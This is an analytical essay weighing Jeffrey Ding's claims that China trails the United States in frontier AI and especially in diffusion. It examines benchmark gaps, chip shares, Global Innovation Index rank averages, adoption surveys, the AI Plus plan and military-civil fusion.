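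But K3 was uneven. It solved about 39% of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, while some American models solved close to 90%. British and American government testers found it significantly worse than the best models at hacking tasks, in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot admitted a "noticeable gap in user experience" with the two American leaders, which MarketWatch quoted in *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. According to the essay *On Kimi K3, Its Capabilities and Related Discontents*, a preliminary, unofficial calculation put K3's score on Epoch's index exactly on the existing Chinese trend line, which would mean K3 was about as good as earlier Chinese progress suggested. The public rankings also understated the American lead because they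 left out Mythos, which Anthropic had not released to the public.

Epoch AI also found that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Open and closed models do not correspond exactly to Chinese and American ones, but a Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models four months behind as well, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

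Epoch found that the four-month lag amounted to eight points on its index, which would take about seven months to gain at the frontier's pace of 14 points a year since September 2024. The lag in months can therefore shrink because the leaders have sped up, even if the difference in ability stays the same, which makes the four-month figure less reassuring for China. By late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a lag of up to nine months. He cited export controls, immature Chinese chip technology and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on the answers of a stronger one.

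A reasonable estimate for late 2026 is that China lags the United States by four to nine months overall. It is level or ahead in some kinds of coding and further behind in hard mathematics and hacking. American laboratories still lead, as Ding said they would, but the estimate he and his co-authors gave for the gap, "years, not months", was wrong by 2025 at the latest and probably too high when they wrote it.

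A lead of several months gives American regulators less room than a lead of several years, which weakens one of the essay's two grounds for its conclusion about regulation. The other was that Chinese developers faced stricter rules. DeepSeek came close to OpenAI while working under those rules, which suggests that regulation holds a country back less than Altman feared, although it also means that the authors overrated Chinese regulation as an obstacle. The comparison is limited because many of China's rules concern political speech, which American regulators would probably not restrict.

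### Chips and computing power

The frontier claim has held up best on chips. American companies control roughly 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10%, according to Colin Kahl in Foreign Affairs. The American Mind's *America Is Winning the AI Race* puts the shares at 75% and 15%.

An advantage of that size has produced a lead of only months on benchmarks. Chinese laboratories make up some of the difference through efficiency. CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks. Chinese developers also benefit from following, since they can learn from published methods and distill the leaders' models. According to the essay on Kimi K3, distillation from Anthropic's Claude clearly contributed to K3's success, but explains far from all of it. In that respect the comparison with a cyclist in the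 slipstream still fits, but Chinese developers are much closer to the leaders than Ding thought in 2023.

Benchmarks also don't measure how many chips a country has for running models, so two countries with equally good models could differ greatly in how many people can use them at once.

In an April 2025 interview, *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology* (Wang, 2025), Ding said he had noticed a pattern with Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. The company would announce that it had beaten Nvidia on some benchmark, and closer inspection would raise doubts about efficiency and energy costs. He expected this pattern to continue. Many Chinese companies still preferred Nvidia's chips for both training and running models, partly because developers were used to CUDA, the software used to program those chips.

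Ding was less confident that Nvidia would keep its advantage in the long run. Export controls had removed Huawei's biggest competitor from the Chinese market. If Chinese companies had to buy from Huawei, Huawei could build a customer base and reinvest the profits in better chips until Nvidia's advantage faded.

The first half of this forecast looks sound so far, since Huawei produces only a small fraction of the computing power that Nvidia does, according to the estimate Anthropic cited. DeepSeek V4 is weak evidence either way on Huawei, because CAISI tested the model's abilities on Nvidia chips rather than Chinese ones. The second half, about Huawei growing under the protection of the controls, will take years to check.

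### Did Ding change his ground after DeepSeek?

Ding had already set out the diffusion deficit in his Senate testimony of September 2023, 16 months before R1. That timing makes it unlikely that he turned to adoption only once Chinese models became too good for his claim about the frontier.

Ding had also softened the frontier claim before R1. He called China a "fast follower" in a December 2024 interview, but he was summing up the 2023 essay at the time, so the description is less clear evidence than it seems. Later in the same interview, he said China was getting "pretty close" to the United States on many indicators of innovation, including highly cited papers, patents and language models' performance on benchmarks, and might be ahead on some. He also said the shortage of good Chinese-language text had become less of a handicap because Chinese laboratories now trained on English as well.

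After R1, Ding held the same position on adoption. In March 2025 he argued that the United States was better placed to spread AI because more of its training institutions met a basic standard of quality, according to CSIS's *U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (2025). A month later he told Wang that there was a lot of "momentum and hype" about DeepSeek, but that it was too early to know how well China would adopt AI at scale. Cloud computing makes it easier to bring AI models into a business, and he pointed out that many Chinese companies did not yet use it.

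Ding therefore changed his emphasis but kept an argument he already had. He did not explain to Wang what R1 meant for the verdict of "years, not months", and a forecaster who was that far off on a prominent claim should explain the error to readers. The hedge that China might turn a corner does not explain it, because it included no date or probability.

American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* makes the broader charge that American observers had become complacent. It treats the reaction to DeepSeek as evidence that too many of them thought China incapable of AI breakthroughs, either because it lacked chips or because its companies could only copy. The 2023 essay is open to this criticism because it put so much weight on both chips and borrowed research. Ding was far from alone, however. According to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, specialists had been following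 DeepSeek, but its success was unexpected in the broader American debate.

American Affairs also calls DeepSeek's technical advances overstated. Its main warning is that China may be right that the benefits of AI will come from applying it widely, while Americans measure progress by frontier benchmarks. Ding agrees that the benefits will come from wide use but doubts that China is good at obtaining them.

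The Beijing Cultural Review, an influential Chinese journal, made a different criticism in an editorial that Ding published in issue 308 of his newsletter. Marianne Lu's *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?* summarizes it. The editors accused Silicon Valley investors of playing up rivalry with China to protect their own interests. Ding has a similar suspicion about officials in Washington. The editors also took DeepSeek's modest resources as proof that large amounts of capital do not determine innovation. Ding thought some of the editorial's comparisons were "overly crude". The claim about capital goes too far, since the companies with the most computing power were still ahead in 2026.

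The editors' most serious challenge to Ding is their claim that DeepSeek's models had rapidly entered schools, hospitals and factories because they were cheap and easy to run locally. If this is true on a large scale, it counts against Ding's claim about adoption, but the passages Lu quotes contain no figures.

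## Evidence from adoption statistics and surveys

Most of the figures behind Ding's adoption claim date from 2017 to 2021, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They show how China adopted earlier technologies, such as cloud computing and factory software, and Ding infers from them how it will adopt AI. Newer figures on AI itself are more favorable to China, but many count people who have opened a chatbot rather than firms that have changed how they work.

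### Sorting the Global Innovation Index

Ding's broadest measure comes from the Global Innovation Index, an annual ranking by Cornell University, the business school INSEAD and the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency. The 2020 edition ranks 131 economies on roughly 80 indicators. In *China's Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies*, his February 2023 testimony to a congressional commission, Ding sorted indicators from the index into an innovation group and a diffusion group. He then averaged each country's ranks within each group, so a lower average is better.

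| | Innovation average | Diffusion average | Gap within the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 13.8 | 47.2 | 33.4 |
| United States | 11.9 | 26.9 | 15.0 |
| **Gap between the countries** | 1.9 | 20.3 | 18.4 |

The innovation group includes the quality of a country's top three universities and the research spending of its top three firms. WIPO's *2020 年全球创新指数* (2020), the Chinese edition of the Global Innovation Index, ranked China third in the world on both. The diffusion group includes links between universities and businesses, on which China ranked 29th.

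The United States also ranks 15 places lower on diffusion than on innovation, so a large part of China's 33-place gap isn't unique to China. The difference between the two countries' gaps, 18.4 places, is the best measure of Ding's claim.

In April 2025, The Economist took Ding's result to mean that China was the world's 14th-best innovator and only its 47th-best adopter. But Ding had averaged China's ranks on separate indicators, which doesn't give its overall rank. A country that came tenth on every indicator would average 10, yet it could still rank first overall if its rivals came first on some indicators and 60th on others. Finding China's place among adopters would require calculating the same average for all 131 economies and ranking the results.

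Averaging ranks can also produce a very different result from averaging scores. WIPO uses five indicators, including high-technology imports and foreign investment, to measure how much outside knowledge a country's businesses absorb. China ranked 28th, 5th, 78th, 100th and 12th on them, an average of 44.6, but it ranked sixth in the world when WIPO combined the underlying scores. Where most countries have similar scores on an indicator, a slightly lower score can drop a country dozens of places, so an average of ranks can exaggerate the weakness.

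The choice of indicators matters just as much. Suppose an analyst measured diffusion with seven of WIPO's indicators: access to information technology (China came 71st), use of it (53rd), university–industry collaboration (29th), business clusters (25th), certified quality management (24th), software spending (23rd) and the share of firms that train their workers (1st). China's average rank would be 32.3. Adding foreign students (101st) and inflows of foreign investment (100th) would worsen the average by 15 places, to 47.4. Both additions are defensible, since Ding's theory stresses learning from abroad.

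Ding's innovation average for China depends less on the choice of indicators. WIPO's nine indicators for research and knowledge creation give China an average of 15.1, close to Ding's 13.8. A different selection would also change the American diffusion average, so this comparison casts more doubt on China's diffusion average of 47.2 than on the finding that China trails the United States.

Some of the inputs were old even in 2020. WIPO's country brief *China* (2020) dates its figure for firms that train their workers to 2011 and takes its figure for university–industry collaboration from a 2017 survey. WIPO's own "knowledge diffusion" group, in which China came 21st, can't replace Ding's sorting because it covers licensing income, technology exports and investment abroad, and so mainly measures knowledge leaving a country.

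### Connections, cloud computing and engineers

Ding supplements the index with three narrower comparisons, none of which measures the use of AI.

| Measure | Date | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank on the ICT Development Index | 2017 report | 83rd | 16th |
| Firms using cloud computing | 2018 | Less than half the American rate | Over 85% |
| Universities meeting a minimum standard in AI research | 2020–2021 | 29 | 159 |

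The International Telecommunication Union, another United Nations agency, compiled the first of these to compare access to and use of information and communications technology (ICT). It mostly reflects people's and households' phone and internet connections, so it has little bearing on whether a factory can use AI. It is also the most dated of the three, but Ding still wrote in the present tense that China "ranks eighty-third in the world", without giving the ranking's year, in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024).

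Cloud computing is more closely connected to AI, because a firm that uses it can rent a model instead of buying chips. Ding took the 2018 comparison in *China's AI Implementation Gap* from a June 2020 report on cloud security by DongXing Securities, a Chinese brokerage. He attributed China's slow start partly to policy. Censorship and rules on where firms may store data made foreign cloud services hard to access, and large state-owned companies hesitated to entrust their data to an outside provider.

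Ding cited cloud adoption again in his May 2026 reply to Anthropic, writing in ChinAI that the rate across all Chinese businesses is half the American rate. He gave no year or source, and the ratio is so close to the one for 2018 that he may have repeated the old comparison, so it is poor evidence that the gap has lasted. Firms can also use AI without the cloud by running an open-weight model on their own machines, which might suit the state-owned companies that distrust outside providers.

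Ding's evidence on digitization is about as old. He cites a 2020 report by Synced, a Chinese technology outlet, in which fewer than a tenth of small and medium-sized firms had begun using data-based predictions to improve their business, for example in managing supplies. He also says Chinese businesses have been slow to adopt smart sensors, industrial software and industrial robots. His claim about robots, at least, is out of date. By 2025 China had more robots per manufacturing worker than almost any rich country, according to The Economist.

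The university comparison is the one Ding connects most directly to AI. A university meets his standard if it employs at least one researcher who has published at a leading AI conference. He uses this standard to check quality, because counts of computer science graduates make China look strong regardless of what the graduates learned.

But Ding's test measures research, while his theory is about ordinary engineers. A college can teach students to fit an existing model to a production line even if none of its staff write conference papers. In Ding's own history of the machine-tool era, practical colleges did more for American industry than better research centers did for its rivals, so the colleges that fail his test could be the important ones.

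Dahlia Peterson, an analyst at CSET, described many such colleges at the same hearing of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (2023). The Education Ministry created a standard undergraduate major in AI in 2019, and 440 universities offered it by 2022. The 95 institutions that added it in 2022 were mostly lower-tier, and several were vocational colleges in rural areas. Peterson thought they could enlarge the supply of AI workers, but warned that many might have poor curricula and too few teaching resources. The first 35 programs were not due to produce graduates until spring 2023, so Ding's 2020–2021 count predates all graduates of the new major. Ding told the commission that it was too early to judge the reforms.

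China's Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security estimated in 2020 that the country lacked more than 5 million AI workers and had one qualified person for every ten openings. Another official report found 17 people for every 100 jobs in developing AI applications. Ding rightly cites the shortage of 5 million as an obstacle to adoption, but unfilled jobs are also a sign of demand, since firms with no interest in AI would not have advertised them.

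His evidence on links between universities and industry is better suited to his argument. From 2015 to 2019, American researchers published more than twice as many AI papers with both company and university authors as Chinese researchers did. China's state news agency also listed weak exchange between universities and companies among five shortcomings in the country's AI workforce. But joint papers still measure research, so the count would not include a company that hires a local college to retrain its technicians.

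### The Economist turns the theory around

The Economist accepted Ding's premise that wide use matters more than invention, but used it to question his forecast. Its April 2025 article used WIPO's latest figures to rank China 32nd in the world for diffusion, up 15 places since 2020. WIPO does not rank countries by adoption in Ding's sense, so the magazine presumably repeated his averaging with newer data. If so, 32 is also an average of ranks and is equally sensitive to the choice of indicators.

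Part of the rise may also come from changes in the index. WIPO's *Global Innovation Index 2023* (2023) ranked China 27th for infrastructure, a category that has included access to information technology, and the *Global Innovation Index 2024* (2024) ranked it fifth. A country can't improve its infrastructure that much in a year, so new data or methods probably account for most of the jump. WIPO warned in its 2020 brief on China that such changes affect comparisons between years. China has very likely improved since 2020, but the 15-place rise is an unreliable measure of how much.

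The Economist also cited surveys of AI use. IBM found that 50% of Chinese companies used AI, compared with a third of American ones, and McKinsey found that 19% of people in China used it at work, compared with 12% in North America. Unlike Ding's three comparisons, these surveys at least measure AI use.

Survey results depend heavily on whom the researchers asked and what they counted as use. The US Census Bureau, which surveys American businesses of all sizes, found in early 2024 that only about 5% had recently used AI to produce goods or services. IBM's American figure is more than six times as high, a much larger difference than IBM found between China and the United States. The IBM survey therefore gives little idea of how a small parts supplier in China compares with one in the United States.

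Spending figures, however, suggest that American companies are ahead in adopting AI. Vendors such as Microsoft and Salesforce are building AI into business software, and the American market for such software is about ten times the size of China's. Lower prices in China exaggerate the difference, because the same amount of money buys more AI there. Even so, the small Chinese market is consistent with Ding's account of firms that never got used to paying for software. Goldman Sachs expected 40% of American firms and 30% of Chinese firms to have adopted AI by 2030.

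The Economist found that AI adoption in China was concentrated in government, consumer technology and manufacturing. By one estimate, the state made up about half the demand for DeepSeek's model. Adoption in government and consumer technology is consistent with Ding's account of high-speed rail and mobile payments, since the state can pay for what it wants and consumers can try a free chatbot without any expertise.

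Manufacturing is harder for Ding to explain. He expected high prices and scarce engineers to hold China back there, yet 43% of Chinese venture capital in AI went into manufacturing in 2024, compared with 3% in the United States. Venture capital shows where investors expect customers, so it is weaker evidence of adoption than a count of factories using the products. But China makes nearly 30% of the world's manufactured goods, so if its factories do adopt AI widely, slow progress in offices and shops would matter less.

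### The AI Plus plan

Beijing has adopted much of Ding's emphasis. In August 2025 the State Council published detailed guidelines for AI Plus, a policy of bringing AI into research, industry, consumption, public services and government. The guidelines set a target of more than 70% adoption of intelligent devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030.

The plan removes one reason to doubt China, that its leaders cared mainly about breakthroughs. In 2023 Ding cited evidence that the government prioritized research over broad education. In 2018, China spent less public money on education as a share of its economy than Brazil, Malaysia, Mexico or South Africa, and far more on research.

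A target is not evidence of adoption, and officials can meet one in ways that change little. An earlier plan had called for at least 100 university programs combining AI with another subject, such as biology or law. Universities opened far more AI majors than that, but Peterson told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that it was unclear how many of the 440 combined AI with another subject. A ministry that counts devices and agents could run into the same problem, since a factory can install an AI agent that its workers don't use.

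### Trying AI, using it and reorganizing work

China has the most generative AI users. The China Internet Network Information Center, which compiles the official count, reported 602 million users in December 2025, or 42.8% of the population. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found that 54.6% of working-age Americans used generative AI in August 2025.

The 12-point difference is misleading because the Chinese percentage covers the whole population, while the American one covers only people aged 18 to 64. About 61% of Americans are in that age range, so 54.6% of them is roughly a third of all Americans. If about a quarter of the remaining Americans also used generative AI, the national rate would equal China's 42.8%. Teenagers use chatbots heavily and the youngest and oldest people hardly use them, so the two countries probably have similar adoption rates.

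For Ding's argument, a person who asks a chatbot one question should count for much less than one who relies on it every day. Ding made this distinction using an April 2024 Reuters Institute survey, in which only 7% of Americans and 1% of Japanese used ChatGPT daily. Many respondents across the six countries surveyed, which did not include China, had tried such tools only once or twice. Use has grown greatly since then, but national user totals still combine occasional and daily users.

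People can use AI regularly without changing how their firm operates. An accountant who drafts emails with a chatbot every morning may save half an hour while the firm organizes its work as before. Ding expects the large gains to come when firms redesign their work around the technology, as they did with the electric motor.

To show that Chinese firms had not reached that stage, he cites a 2023 report by the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone, which found that many industrial companies "do not really use large models". The models performed poorly on specialized tasks, adapting them took expensive labor, and buyers had no good way to compare them. Better and cheaper models have since reduced the first two obstacles. In 2024, for example, ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao chatbot to 99% below ChatGPT's. But adapting a model to a particular factory still takes someone who understands both.

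Both sides have little evidence on firms' use of AI in 2026. Ding's newest figure, on cloud computing, is undated, and the surveys that favor China are from 2024 or earlier. A fair test would be to ask ordinary firms in both countries the same questions about how often they use AI and for what, and then check whether those that had reorganized their work produced more per worker. Until someone does that, the consumer figures are a good reason to reject any broad claim that the Chinese are slow to adopt AI, while Ding's narrower claim about businesses is plausible but unproved.

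### Civil-military integration

Ding's forthcoming paper in Security Studies extends the argument to the armed forces. Many American analysts fear China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which is meant to let the army draw on civilian technology and talent. Dario Amodei similarly wrote in January 2025 that China could probably direct more talent, capital and focus to military uses of AI if its models were as good as American ones.

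Ding finds that China shares resources between military and industrial uses less efficiently than the United States, based on a "four-channel measure" of that efficiency. He previewed this finding in ChinAI. He adds that the American military probably leads the world in using private technology firms to adopt cloud computing.

In her testimony, Peterson cited an earlier CSET finding that China's state-owned defense companies drew about three quarters of their graduate recruits from the "Seven Sons", seven universities whose core mission is defense research. That looks more like a separate supply of military engineers than a pool shared with civilian industry.

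But efficiency in sharing is different from how much AI an army has in service. All the Seven Sons offer the AI major, so the separate supply includes people trained in AI. A country that duplicates laboratories and staff at great expense would score badly on Ding's measure but could still equip the few units that matter most in a war.
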